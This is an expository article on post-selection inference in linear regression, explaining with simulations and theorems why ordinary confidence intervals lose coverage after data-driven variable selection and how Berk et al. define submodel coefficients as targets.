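# Post-selection inference: valid confidence intervals after choosing a model from the data, and why the Berk et al. guarantee for linear models does not extend to neural networks

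## Linear regression, confidence intervals and variable selection

Post-selection inference is the branch of statistics that deals with conclusions drawn from a model the analyst chose by looking at the data. The textbook formulas for confidence intervals assume the analyst chose the model before seeing the data. In practice, analysts often try many models, keep one, and apply the textbook formulas to the same data. The resulting 95% intervals contain the true value less than 95% of the time. For linear regression, Berk, Brown and colleagues showed in *Valid Post-Selection Inference* (2013) how to widen the intervals so that they stay valid however the analyst picked the variables. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks because the argument depends on features of linear regression that they lack.

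### Least squares and the t-ratio

Linear regression relates a numerical outcome, the response, to a set of other measurements, the predictors. Kuchibhotla, Kolassa and Kuffner (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference*, use a well-worn example. The response is the median house value in each census tract of Boston, and the 13 predictors include the concentration of nitrogen oxide in the air, the crime rate, the number of rooms and the ratio of pupils to teachers. With n observations and p predictors, the model for observation i is

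$$Y_i = \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2} + \dots + \beta_p x_{ip} + \varepsilon_i .$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is a slope, the average difference in the response that goes with a one-unit difference in predictor j when the other predictors in the equation stay the same. A column of ones among the predictors supplies the intercept. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is noise, which the textbook model assumes is independent across observations and normally distributed, with mean zero and constant variance $\sigma^2$. Berk and colleagues also treat the predictor values as fixed, so only the response is random. A "new sample" then means the same tracts with the same predictor values and new noise.

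Nobody observes the true slopes. Least squares estimates them by the values that make the sum of squared gaps between observed and fitted responses as small as possible. For a single slope there is a helpful way to write the answer. Regress predictor j on all the other predictors and keep what is left over, the part of it that the others cannot reproduce. Call this leftover vector $\tilde{x}_j$. Then

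$$\hat\beta_j = \frac{\tilde{x}_j^{T} Y}{\|\tilde{x}_j\|^2}, \qquad \text{standard error of } \hat\beta_j = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\|\tilde{x}_j\|}.$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true slope. If predictor j nearly duplicates some of the others, little is left over, so $\|\tilde{x}_j\|$ is small and the standard error is large. The formula also uses $\hat\sigma$, an estimate of the noise level. To compute it, one usually divides the sum of squared residuals from the regression on all p predictors by n − p and takes the square root.

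Dividing the estimation error by the standard error gives the t-ratio:

$$t_j = \frac{\hat\beta_j - \beta_j}{\hat\sigma / \|\tilde{x}_j\|}.$$

The ratio $(\hat\beta_j - \beta_j)/\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta_j)$ measures how many standard errors separate the estimate from the true slope. Under the textbook assumptions it follows Student's t-distribution with n − p degrees of freedom whatever the true slopes are, so its distribution is known even though $\beta_j$ is not. In large samples the ratio lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time; with 10 degrees of freedom the limits are about ±2.23. Solving for $\beta_j$ gives the 95% confidence interval, which in large samples is the estimate plus or minus about 1.96 standard errors. For example, an estimate of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.8 gives an interval from 0.43 to 3.57.

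The interval comes from rearranging the t-ratio, so it misses the true slope $\beta_j$ exactly when the t-ratio exceeds 1.96 in absolute value. A significance test uses the same ratio with zero in place of $\beta_j$. The slope is "significant at the 5% level" if this ratio exceeds 1.96 in absolute value, which happens exactly when the interval excludes zero.

### Coverage

The 95% describes the procedure that turns data into intervals, not the particular interval from 0.43 to 3.57, which either contains the true slope or does not. If someone drew a thousand new samples and computed an interval from each, the intervals would differ, but about 950 of them would contain the same true slope. Coverage is the proportion of repeated samples in which the interval contains the quantity it is meant to contain, called its target.

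Nominal coverage is the share of intervals that should contain the true value if the formula's assumptions hold. Actual coverage can be lower, for instance because the noise estimate is poor or the t-ratio does not follow the assumed distribution. A reader cannot tell from a single interval whether its actual coverage is 95% or 60%.

Regression tables usually hold many intervals, and 95% coverage for each one does not guarantee a 95% chance that all of them contain their targets. For ten independent intervals, that chance is 0.95 to the tenth power, about 60%, so at least one misses in roughly 40% of samples. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review of variable selection methods, applies the same arithmetic to selection. If an analyst has ten candidate predictors, all unrelated to the response and to each other, and keeps the one that fits best, there is about a 40% chance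 that it passes a 5% significance test.

The oldest repair is the Bonferroni correction, which Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, credit to a 1961 paper by Olive Jean Dunn. It divides the permitted error among the intervals. For ten intervals and a total error of 5%, the analyst computes ten 99.5% intervals. The probability that at least one misses its target is then at most the sum of the separate probabilities, ten times 0.5%, or 5%, whether or not the intervals are independent. The correction therefore gives simultaneous coverage, meaning a probability of at least 95% that all ten intervals contain their targets. The multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 2.81, which makes every interval about 43% wider.

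The multiplier grows slowly with the number of intervals, from 3.48 for a hundred to about 4.06 for a thousand. The count has to include every interval the analyst might have reported, even those left out of the paper. An analyst who looks at ten slopes and reports only the most impressive one still has to correct for ten.

### How analysts choose variables

Few analysts keep every predictor they have. *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression* (Breiman, 1992) describes the trade-off. Each extra coefficient adds variance, because the data must be used to estimate one more number, while each omitted predictor may add bias. Analysts also like simple models, since five variables are easier to think about than forty, although Breiman warned that this simplicity can be misleading.

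A regression that uses only a subset M of the predictors is a submodel. The 13 Boston predictors allow 8,191 nonempty submodels. The model universe is the set of submodels from which the analyst picks, and it is fixed before anyone sees the response. A selection rule is any map from the observed data to the submodel that the analyst reports. The rule need not be an algorithm. Berk and colleagues list three ways in which data shape the choice, and only one of them involves an algorithm.

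Formal selection follows an explicit procedure. In forward stepwise selection, the analyst starts with no predictors, adds the one that improves the fit most, and repeats until no remaining predictor improves it enough to pass a preset threshold. Backward elimination starts with all the predictors and drops the weakest at each step.

The lasso selects predictors and fits their coefficients at the same time. It minimises the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, and the predictors with nonzero coefficients are the ones selected; a larger penalty leaves fewer of them. Other methods compare many submodels by a score. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and Mallows's $C_p$ score submodels by how closely they fit the data, with a penalty for each additional coefficient.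 Cross-validation repeatedly holds out part of the data and scores each submodel by how well it predicts that part.

In informal selection, the analyst looks at a residual plot, sees a curve or a cluster of outliers, and changes the equation. In post hoc selection, the analyst drops a predictor because it measures much the same thing as another, or because it is too expensive to collect for the little it adds to the predictions. Kuchibhotla and colleagues describe an analyst who changes the model because the conclusion was unexpected. They point out that analysts also choose transformations of the response, or the cut-off that divides a continuous measurement into groups, after looking at the data.

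A single analysis can easily include a few stepwise runs with different settings, some diagnostic plots, a discussion with a colleague and a final adjustment. No one could write down the resulting selection rule as a formula, but it is still a selection rule, because different response data might have led the same people to a different submodel.

That makes the selected submodel random, like the estimates computed from it. In the Boston data, for example, stepwise regression kept 11 of the 13 predictors when run on all the tracts, but 10 when Kuchibhotla and colleagues ran it on a random half of them. When the predictor values are fixed, selection can invalidate the ordinary intervals only if it uses the response. If an analyst drops a predictor because it nearly duplicates another, without looking at house values, the intervals remain valid.

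### The assumption and the early warnings

Classical theory assumes that the model, the hypotheses and the parameters of interest are fixed before anyone sees the data. Berk and colleagues describe this as a "wall of separation" between choosing a model and analysing the data, and Garcia Rasines and Young (2025), in *Sampling models for selective inference*, observe that most statistical methods still depend on it. The standard confidence interval for a slope relies on the t-ratio following the t-distribution, which it does when the slope was named in advance. If the analyst reports a slope because its estimate came out large, the reported cases include a disproportionate number in which noise pushed the estimate up, and the t-ratios of reported slopes have some other distribution. *Upper bounds on the minimum coverage probability of confidence intervals in regression* (2007) uses the term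 "naive" for an interval computed after selection as though the model had been given beforehand.

Statisticians have known about the problem since at least 1940, when Harold Hotelling raised it in his paper *The Selection of Variates for Use in Prediction*. Kuchibhotla and colleagues quote his warning against the "fallacies of selection among numerous results", which means picking the most significant-looking result and treating it as the only one examined.

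The economist Tjalling Koopmans encountered this problem in modelling supply, demand and investment. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, noted that when the same data influence the choice of model and supply the estimates, the calculated variances no longer measure reliability as they would for a model known in advance to be valid. Koopmans offered no remedy and listed the problem among several that needed fundamental research. Another was that researchers do not really believe any of their models is exactly true and hope only for a good enough approximation. In a second 1949 paper, quoted by Neufeld and colleagues, Koopmans admitted that "we constantly take hints from the data" when choosing which hypotheses to test on those same data.

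In 1992 Breiman complained that analysts chose the size of a submodel by an ad hoc rule and then reported a measure of its fit, such as $R^2$ (the share of variation that the equation accounts for) or $C_p$, as if no search had taken place. Breiman called this "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". Later authors usually quote the phrase about confidence intervals and tests after selection, but the immediate complaint was about measures of fit.

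Breiman repeated an example from Mallows, the inventor of $C_p$, that shows how far off such a figure can be. Suppose that there are 40 uncorrelated predictors and none is related to the response. Choosing the submodel with the lowest $C_p$ still keeps about 16% of them, or about six. The squared error of the fitted equation, measured against the true mean, averages about 23 times the noise variance. The $C_p$ estimate of that error averages about minus 10 times the noise variance, although a squared error cannot be negative. The estimate is wrong because its derivation assumes that the subset was chosen without using the data.

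The practice is still common three decades later. Neufeld and colleagues point to documented cases in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. They suspect that statisticians share the blame, since introductory textbooks teach stepwise selection alongside classical p-values without mentioning that the selection invalidates the p-values.

If an analyst writes down a selection algorithm in advance, provides for every eventuality and follows it exactly, a theorist can in principle work out how that algorithm distorts the confidence intervals and correct for it. Berk and colleagues doubted that much data analysis outside well-run clinical trials meets this standard, and a correction that requires it leaves out most of the people who need one. They asked the harder question of what a confidence interval can still guarantee when the model was chosen from the data by a process that nobody recorded and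 nobody could repeat.

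## How selection makes ordinary intervals miss

Suppose the true slope is zero and an analyst reports the estimated slope only when it is significant at the 5% level. The test and the 95% interval both use the ratio of the estimate to its standard error, so the interval excludes zero whenever the analyst reports the slope. The interval therefore contains the true slope in 95% of all samples but in none of the samples where the slope is reported.

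A looser entry rule reduces the undercoverage but does not eliminate it. In *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010) ran stepwise regression at the default setting of the statistics package SAS, which admits a predictor at the 15% significance level. A single predictor with a true slope of zero passes that test in 15% of samples. In a third of those samples the 95% interval excludes zero, so only about 67% of the reported intervals contain the true slope.

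### What a threshold does to the estimate

Selection also biases the estimates of slopes that are small but real. Lukacs and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 40 observations and eight predictors. One predictor had a true slope of 0.05, and the other seven were unrelated to the response. When stepwise regression kept the real predictor, its estimated slope averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value.

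A short calculation shows where the excess comes from. Write s for the standard error, δ for the true slope divided by s, and c for the number of standard errors an estimate needs in order to enter. If the estimate is normally distributed around the true slope β, its average over the samples in which it enters is

$$E[\hat\beta \mid \text{selected}] = \beta + s\,\frac{\varphi(c-\delta)-\varphi(c+\delta)}{P(\text{selected})},$$

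where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. In this simulation s is about 0.158 and the 15% rule makes c about 1.44, so an estimate has to lie beyond ±0.23 to get in. An accurate estimate of 0.05 has no chance. The predictor enters in about 17% of samples, and the formula puts its average there at 0.168, the figure in the simulation. By the same arithmetic, about 23% of the estimates that enter have the wrong sign.

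When the true slope is exactly zero, the added term vanishes because the positive and negative errors cancel, but the individual estimates are still far from zero. Kuchibhotla and colleagues illustrated this by simulating three correlated, normally distributed predictors and an unrelated response with mean 1 and variance 9. They ran forward stepwise regression, kept the submodel with the lowest $C_p$, and plotted the estimated slope of the first predictor over the runs in which the final submodel contained it. The histogram has two humps, one on each side of zero, and a dip in the middle where the textbook bell curve is highest. An interval that takes its multiplier from the bell curve therefore need not cover the true slope 95% of the time.

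With more predictors, the distribution of each estimate becomes more irregular, because it also depends on which other predictors were selected. Zhang, Khalili and Asgharian (2022), in *Post-model-selection inference in linear regression models*, describe the distribution after selection as a mixture with one component for each submodel that the rule might pick. In their simulations they found two humps, long tails and skewness in both directions, and no pattern for predicting the coverage in advance.

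### The winner of many

The cleanest case has no regression in it. An analyst has d independent estimates, each with a known standard error, and all the true effects are zero. The analyst reports the estimate furthest from zero with its ordinary 95% interval. Divide each estimate by its standard error and call the results $Z_1, \dots, Z_d$. The interval around the winner contains zero only if the winner lies within 1.96 of zero. Since the winner is the most extreme, that happens only if all the others do as well:

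$$P(\text{covers}) = P\big(\max_k |Z_k| \le 1.96\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{d} P(|Z_k| \le 1.96) = 0.95^d .$$

| Number of estimates d | Coverage of the winner's 95% interval | Median distance of the winner from zero, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 2.70 |

This is also the probability that all d intervals contain their targets at once. If any of them misses, the interval around the most extreme estimate also misses, and that is the one reported. The interval for a candidate named in advance, say the seventh, still covers its target 95% of the time. Coverage of the reported interval collapses because its candidate is chosen using the data.

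Neufeld and colleagues ran a version of this in 2026 and extended it to two methods that look much less like picking a winner. They used nominal 90% intervals and 2,000 simulated data sets per setting.

In the winner example, the analyst picks the largest of 100 independent normal estimates, each with true mean zero and known variance 1. A 90% interval lies wholly above zero when the estimate exceeds 1.645, which has a 5% chance for each candidate. The winner's interval therefore covers zero only if none of the 100 estimates exceeds 1.645, and the probability of that is again 0.95 to the power 100. This predicts that the interval will cover zero in about 12 of 2,000 data sets, and it did so in 17.

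The second example is a regression tree, which splits observations into groups with similar responses. Here it splits 200 observations once, using the predictor, out of 20, and the cut-off that best separate the responses. The analyst then computes an interval for the mean response in the group with the higher average. Without a signal, every observation has the same true mean, so the two groups' averages differ only because of noise.

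In the last example, the k-means clustering algorithm divides 200 observations on 20 features into two groups, and the quantity of interest is how far the groups differ on the first feature. The algorithm groups observations partly by their values of that feature, so some difference appears even when all the true means are equal. Biologists do something close to this when they sort cells into types by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the types.

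| What the analyst selects | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 100 estimates | 0.0085 | 0.779 | 0.888 |
| Region of a regression tree | 0.358 | 0.887 | 0.910 |
| Difference between two clusters | 0.370 | 0.858 | 0.906 |

In the winner example, the signal is the true effect of one candidate, 3.5 or 7 standard errors, while the other 99 effects are zero. In the tree example, it is a jump in the mean response of 1.5 or 4 noise standard deviations where one predictor exceeds 1. In the clustering example, it is a shift of 2 or 4 in the first five features of 80 observations. Searching over the cut-offs of 20 predictors reduces coverage less than searching over 100 separate estimates, probably because neighbouring cut-offs give nearly the same groups and so add few independent tries. Even so, coverage of 36% is far below the nominal 90%.

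### Freedman's experiment

The classic demonstration in regression is David Freedman's 1983 paper *A Note on Screening Regression Equations*. Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, so no column had any true relationship to another. He treated the last column as the response and regressed it on the other 50. He then kept the predictors that were significant at the 25% level and ran a second regression on only those, using the same data.

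Freedman repeated this ten times. The blog post *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) repeated it a thousand times. In the first regression the average $R^2$ was 0.50, as expected with 50 useless predictors and 100 observations. The F-test, which tests whether the predictors as a group explain more variation than chance would, gave an average p-value of 0.50, as it should when no predictor matters. The typical second regression falsely appeared to find a real relationship. Its average $R^2$ was lower, at 0.31, but the average F-statistic rose from 1.05 to 3.28 and the average p-value dropped to 0.011.

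On average, about 12 or 13 predictors pass the screening. If the analyst had picked 12 or 13 useless predictors in advance, their $R^2$ would have averaged about 0.125. The selected predictors reach 0.31 because they are the quarter of the candidates that happened to line up best with the noise. The F-test in the second regression adjusts for 12 predictors, although the analyst chose them from 50. Freedman concluded that uncritical use of standard methods leads to models that "appear to have a lot of explanatory power" when there are many unrelated variables.

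Lukacs and colleagues applied the design to confidence intervals on a smaller scale. They simulated 10,000 data sets, each with 40 observations and 20 predictors unrelated to the response, and ran stepwise selection at the 15% level. The 95% intervals for the selected slopes covered zero, the true value, 41.9% of the time on average, and coverage was between 40% and 45% for every predictor. If the entry level had been 5%, coverage would have been zero.

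That 42% is well below the 67% from the simple threshold argument. Much of the gap probably comes from the noise estimate. Each useless predictor that enters the equation fits some of the noise, which shrinks the residuals and therefore $\hat\sigma$. A smaller $\hat\sigma$ raises the t-ratios of the predictors not yet selected, so more of them enter, and it shortens every interval in the final equation.

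*Honest confidence intervals for the error variance in stepwise regression* discusses an extreme example, a regression used to teach MBA students about overfitting. The data have 48 observations, one sensible predictor (the return on the S&P 500 share index) and 50 columns of random numbers. Stepwise regression kept the index and 16 of the random columns. The index has a t-ratio of 4.94. One random column has a t-ratio of −7.79, and its ordinary 95% interval runs from about −0.052 to −0.031, although its true slope is zero. A Bonferroni correction for 50 tests would still have found this column significant, because the standard error itself was wrong. The usual safeguard is to estimate the noise from the regression on all the predictors, but that was impossible here because there were more predictors than observations.

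Lukacs and colleagues recommend averaging the estimates over a set of submodels instead of picking one. Each submodel is weighted by how well it scores, and a slope counts as zero in every submodel that omits its predictor. For real research, they advise drawing up a reasonable set beforehand, from theory and earlier studies, rather than using all possible submodels. Their simulation did average over all 1,048,576 submodels, and the resulting intervals had coverage between 94% and 97%. But the simulation favored the method, because averaging in all those zeros pulls the estimates towards zero, and the true slope of every predictor was zero.

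### Close calls and obvious choices

In the strong-signal column of Neufeld and colleagues' results, coverage is close to 90% throughout, without any correction. When one candidate's true effect is seven standard errors and the rest are zero, the selection rule picks that candidate in practically every sample. The rule still uses the data, but the intervals behave almost as if the analyst had named the candidate beforehand.

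They also looked at an intermediate case, in which the best candidate's true effect was four standard errors. The ordinary 90% interval covered 85.2% of the time overall. When the best candidate won, coverage was 93.6%, above the nominal level, because that candidate tends to lose when its estimate is much too low. When a wrong candidate won, coverage was zero. A candidate with no effect can win only if its estimate is much too high, and its 90% interval then excludes its true effect of zero. These coverage rates imply that a wrong candidate won in about 9% of the samples.

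In regression, coverage is often lowest when a predictor's true slope is near the selection threshold, and the interval affected can be that of another predictor that is always kept in the model. Suppose that two predictors have a correlation of 0.8 and the noise level is known. An analyst wants the slope of the first in the model that contains both, but drops the second if it is not significant at the 5% level. Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval for the first slope then depends on how far the true second slope is from zero.

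| True slope of the second predictor, in standard errors | Chance of dropping it | Coverage for the first slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 93% |
| 1 | 83% | 76% |
| 2 | 48% | 61% |
| 3 | 15% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 95% |

When the second predictor's true effect is zero, the analyst nearly always drops it, and dropping it is harmless. When the effect is five standard errors, the analyst always keeps it. When the effect is two standard errors, the analyst drops the predictor about half the time, and the first predictor's estimate then includes part of the second's effect. That estimate is on average 2.7 of its standard errors away from the target, and the interval around it is also shorter, because leaving out one of two correlated predictors reduces the standard error.

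This result depends on which slope the interval is meant to cover. If the target is the first predictor's slope in whichever model is selected, coverage in the same example stays at about 93% or more. *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (2014) includes an example in which the naive interval's coverage never falls below its nominal level, even after selection.

Ordinary intervals also miss when the effects are real. Zhang and colleagues simulated a regression in which five predictors had nonzero slopes and selected variables with three penalised methods, each tuned by cross-validation. The methods were the lasso, the elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, and SCAD, whose penalty levels off so that it does not shrink large coefficients. They refitted the selected submodel by least squares and computed ordinary 95% intervals for the five slopes. Coverage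 ranged from 36% to 87%. The lasso did best on one slope, at 74%, and worst on another, at 49%. SCAD covered that second slope 74% of the time but a different one only 36% of the time. An analyst could not have guessed from the method alone which intervals to distrust.

### Why a larger sample does not settle it

For any fixed nonzero slope, more data helps because the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A slope that is two standard errors from zero with 100 observations is about six from zero with 900, so the choice to keep the variable becomes obvious.

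But the analyst doesn't know the true slope, and the slopes with poor coverage get closer to zero as the sample grows. Coverage in the table above depends only on the slope's distance from zero in standard errors. If a slope is two standard errors from zero with 100 observations, a slope one tenth that size is two standard errors from zero with 10,000 observations, and coverage is 61% in both cases. Some slopes are therefore near the threshold at every sample size. Analysts with large data sets are also tempted to add more predictors and look for subtler effects, so they may well encounter such slopes.

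A more cautious selection rule lowers the worst-case coverage. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores submodels as AIC does, but with a penalty that grows with the sample size. It is consistent, meaning that the probability that it picks the smallest correct submodel approaches one as the sample grows. In the two-predictor example, it drops the second predictor when its t-ratio is below roughly the square root of log n, which is 2.15 for 100 observations and 3.03 for 10,000. Over that range, the lowest coverage across all possible second slopes falls from about 55% to about 31%, because the higher threshold lets the rule discard effects that are larger relative to their standard errors, which causes more bias.

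*Upper bounds on the minimum coverage probability of confidence intervals in regression* lists earlier work meant to dispel the belief that a consistent model-selection rule and a large sample give good coverage. For each fixed slope, coverage does approach its nominal level as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all slopes. Zhang and colleagues credit Paul Kabaila with arguing in 1995 that coverage should therefore mean the lowest coverage over all possible slopes, and most later work on the problem uses that standard.

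### Why bootstrapping the final model does not help

The bootstrap estimates the variability of a statistic by drawing n rows from the data with replacement, recomputing the statistic, repeating this many times and measuring the spread of the results. It doesn't assume normal noise, so it seems like a natural remedy for an estimate whose distribution is no longer normal.

Analysts usually apply the bootstrap by fixing the selected submodel and refitting it to each resample, which does not correct for selection. Suppose the winner of 100 useless candidates has an estimate of 2.7 standard errors. Every resample comes from the data that contain the lucky error, so the resampled estimates scatter around 2.7, not the true value of zero, with a spread of about one standard error. The resulting interval is nearly the ordinary one, and intervals built this way for the winner cover zero about 0.6%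 of the time.

Rerunning the whole selection inside each resample is better, since it shows how unstable the choice is. In Freedman's setting, different predictors would survive from one resample to the next. But this bootstrap still treats the estimates as the truth. For example, a predictor whose true slope is zero might be selected at the 5% level with a t-ratio of 2.1. In fresh data it would be selected 5% of the time. In the resamples its true slope is effectively 2.1 standard errors from zero, so the rule selects it about 56% of the time, and its selection looks much more reliable than it is. A better method of estimating the distribution after selection cannot fix this, because Leeb and Pötscher proved that no estimate of that distribution is accurate uniformly over the possible slopes.

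## What a coefficient means in a selected model

In the example with two correlated predictors, the coverage of the ordinary interval depended on whether its target was the slope in the model with both predictors or the slope in whichever model the analyst selected. Berk et al. targeted the slope in the selected model. This slope, called a submodel coefficient, is adjusted only for the other predictors in that model. Their guarantee holds only for submodel coefficients, so it does not help an analyst who wants to know a different quantity.

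### The best approximation within a submodel

Let μ be the vector of mean responses. In the Boston data, each entry is the average house value a census tract would have over many repetitions of the noise. Berk and colleagues put no restriction on μ, so it may follow a curve or depend on variables that nobody measured.

Let $X_M$ be the table of predictor values with only the columns that belong to submodel M. The submodel coefficients are

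$$\beta_M = (X_M^{T}X_M)^{-1}X_M^{T}\mu = \arg\min_{b}\ \|\mu - X_M b\|^2 .$$

This is the least-squares formula with the mean responses in place of the observed ones, so fitting the submodel to noiseless responses would give exactly $\beta_M$. Among linear combinations of the predictors in M, the one with these coefficients is closest to μ. Because the noise has mean zero, the ordinary estimate $\hat\beta_M$ averages $\beta_M$ over repeated samples, even if the submodel describes the data badly.

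For example, let the mean response be $x^2$ at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and fit a straight line. No line is correct, but the best one has a slope of 4, which can be the target of a confidence interval. This slope is the change per unit of x in the line that approximates the response, a slightly weaker interpretation than the textbook one. The slope also depends on where the analyst observed x. If x is only 0, 1 and 2, the best line for the same curve has a slope of 2.

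The formula for a single slope carries over from ordinary regression, with only the predictors in M doing the adjusting. Berk and colleagues call what is left of predictor j after a regression on the others in M the adjusted predictor, $\tilde{x}_{j\cdot M}$. Then

$$\hat\beta_{j\cdot M} = \frac{\tilde{x}_{j\cdot M}^{T}\,Y}{\|\tilde{x}_{j\cdot M}\|^2}, \qquad \beta_{j\cdot M} = \frac{\tilde{x}_{j\cdot M}^{T}\,\mu}{\|\tilde{x}_{j\cdot M}\|^2}.$$

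The target is also a weighted average, over the observations, of the ratio of the mean response to the adjusted predictor value. The weights are proportional to the square of the adjusted predictor value. This average is defined even if no linear model is correct.

The estimate differs from its target by $\tilde{x}_{j\cdot M}^{T}(Y-\mu)/\|\tilde{x}_{j\cdot M}\|^2$, which consists only of noise. The ordinary interval for a submodel chosen in advance therefore covers $\beta_{j\cdot M}$ at its nominal rate, however wrong the submodel is.

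A valid confidence interval requires a sound estimate of the noise level. Berk and colleagues use one $\hat\sigma$ for all submodels and require it to be independent of the estimated slopes. A submodel's own residuals are unsuitable for estimating the noise. If the submodel omits an important predictor, its residuals contain that predictor's effect as well as noise, and if the analyst selected the submodel for its good fit, its residuals are probably too small.

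### One predictor, many slopes

Berk and colleagues give the example of a regression that predicts how likely people are to buy a high-tech gadget. With age as the only predictor, younger people may be less likely to buy. With income added, younger people may be more likely to buy than older people with the same income. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses when the analyst adjusts for another variable.

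Some invented numbers show how this happens. At a fixed income, each extra decade of age lowers the chance of buying by 3 percentage points. At a fixed age, each extra $10,000 of income raises it by 4 points. Income rises by $10,000 per decade of age, on average. The slope for age alone is then

$$\beta_{\text{age}\cdot\{\text{age}\}} = -3 + 4 \times 1 = +1 .$$

Both slopes are correct. A person ten years older than another is 1 point more likely to buy, but 3 points less likely if the two have the same income. An analyst might well leave income out because it is hard to collect or adds little to the fit. The shorter equation can also be exact. If the predictors and the response jointly follow a normal distribution, the mean response is linear in any subset of the predictors, so every submodel is true.

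With $p$ predictors, each one appears in $2^{p-1}$ submodels and can have a different slope in each, so there are up to $p\,2^{p-1}$ submodel coefficients. The maximum is 4 for age and income, 53,248 for the 13 Boston predictors, and more than 10 million for 20 predictors.

The exception is a set of orthogonal predictors, meaning that no predictor accounts for any part of another. Adjusting a predictor for the others then leaves it unchanged, so its slope is the same in every submodel that includes it. Some designed experiments have orthogonal predictors because the experimenter sets their values, but observational data almost never do.

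### A target that changes with the sample

When the data determine the submodel, they also determine the target. An analyst might keep only age in one sample, which makes the target +1, and keep both age and income in another, which makes the target for age −3. The number of targets also varies, since a submodel has one coefficient for each predictor. If the analyst drops age, its coefficient is undefined and has no interval.

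Berk and colleagues treat a dropped predictor like one that nobody ever considered, whereas the usual view of variable selection is that dropping a predictor amounts to estimating its slope as zero. Their guarantee therefore covers only the slopes in the selected submodel. If a predictor matters whatever the data show, the analyst has to include it in every candidate submodel.

Coverage is still a long-run success rate over repeated samples. In each sample, the analyst selects a submodel and computes its intervals, which succeed if they contain that submodel's own coefficients. An interval containing +1 is a success when the analyst selects age alone, and an interval containing −3 is a success when the analyst selects both predictors. The 95% is the success rate of the whole procedure, including selection.

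### The full-model coefficient as the target

On the rival view, the model with all the predictors describes how the response is generated. Its slopes are the quantities of interest, and a submodel is a convenient way to estimate them. This view is natural when the question is causal. For example, David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld, who introduced the Boston data in 1978, wanted to know how air pollution affects house values. If the analyst drops a predictor that is correlated with both pollution and house values, the slope for pollution includes part of that predictor's effect. An interval can then cover the submodel coefficient 95% of the time and still be misleading about pollution's effect on house values.

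Berk and colleagues accept this and confine their method to equations that describe associations. But they deny that the full model deserves special status in general. It contains only the predictors that someone measured, which are rarely all the relevant ones. Some may be so nearly redundant that the full model provides little information about any slope. Even in causal work, a longer equation can be worse. If pollution lowers house values partly by driving shops away, adjusting for the number of shops removes part of the effect that the analyst wants to measure. Zhang and colleagues add that assuming a linear equation for the true process may lack scientific support.

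### What Leeb and Pötscher proved

The statisticians Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher studied inference after model selection when the target is the full-model coefficient. They assumed, as supporters of that target do, that the full linear model is correct, the noise is normal with constant variance, and there are more observations than predictors. In their setup, an analyst drops predictors by t-tests, fits the rest by least squares, and sets the dropped slopes to zero.

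In the simplest case, only one predictor is a candidate for removal and the analyst wants the slope $\beta_1$ of another. Let $\tilde\beta_1$ be the estimate after selection. To build an interval around it, the analyst would like to know the distribution of its error,

$$G_{n,\beta}(t) = P_{\beta}\big(\sqrt{n}\,(\tilde\beta_1-\beta_1)\le t\big),$$

where multiplying by $\sqrt n$ keeps the error on the same scale as the sample grows. This distribution depends on the unknown slopes, above all on that of the predictor under test, so the analyst has to estimate it.

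Consistent estimators of it exist. For any fixed set of slopes β, the chance that such an estimator $\hat G_n(t)$ misses by more than a given amount goes to zero as the sample grows. But Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, proved that every consistent estimator fails nearby. Take any β in which the predictor under test has a slope of zero. There are positive constants $\delta_0$ and $\rho_0$, the same for every consistent estimator, such that

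$$\sup_{\|b-\beta\|<\rho_0/\sqrt{n}} P_{b}\big(|\hat G_n(t)-G_{n,b}(t)|>\delta_0\big)\ \longrightarrow\ 1 .$$

The estimator misses by more than $\delta_0$ with probability close to one for some set of slopes b within $\rho_0/\sqrt n$ of β, however large the sample. Estimators that aren't consistent also have this problem, because for a small enough threshold, any estimator's worst-case probability of missing by more than the threshold is at least about one half in large samples.

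The cause is again slopes that shrink with the standard error. A slope of zero and a slope of one standard error produce samples that look much alike at every sample size. An estimator that converges to the right distribution when the slope is zero will therefore converge to the same distribution when the slope is one standard error. But the right distributions for the two slopes differ, as the different coverage rates in the two-predictor example showed.

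In *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, Leeb and Pötscher (2006) proved a similar result for the distribution over only those samples that lead to the same selected model. Both results extend to selection by AIC and to estimators that use random numbers, including every form of the bootstrap.

The theorem does not apply if the predictor of interest is uncorrelated, at least in large samples, with the predictors under test. An analyst might try to create this situation by replacing the predictor of interest with its residuals from a regression on the others. But its estimated slope then equals the full-model estimate no matter which other predictors remain, so the analyst has in effect not selected anything. The analyst could instead replace the other predictors with their residuals from a regression on the predictor of interest. The coefficient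 on the predictor of interest then becomes its slope without the others, which is a submodel coefficient. Leeb and Pötscher reject both approaches.

### Why submodel intervals are still possible

The theorem seems to leave no room for valid intervals after selection. Kuchibhotla and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict mainly to the difference in targets. When the full model is correct, the distance between a submodel estimate and the full-model coefficient splits into two parts:

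$$\hat\beta_{j\cdot M}-\beta_j \;=\; \frac{\tilde{x}_{j\cdot M}^{T}(Y-\mu)}{\|\tilde{x}_{j\cdot M}\|^2} \;+\; \big(\beta_{j\cdot M}-\beta_j\big).$$

The fraction is the noise. The bracket is the bias from leaving out predictors, which depends on slopes the analyst does not know. In the gadget example, the bias is 4 points per decade when the model leaves out income.

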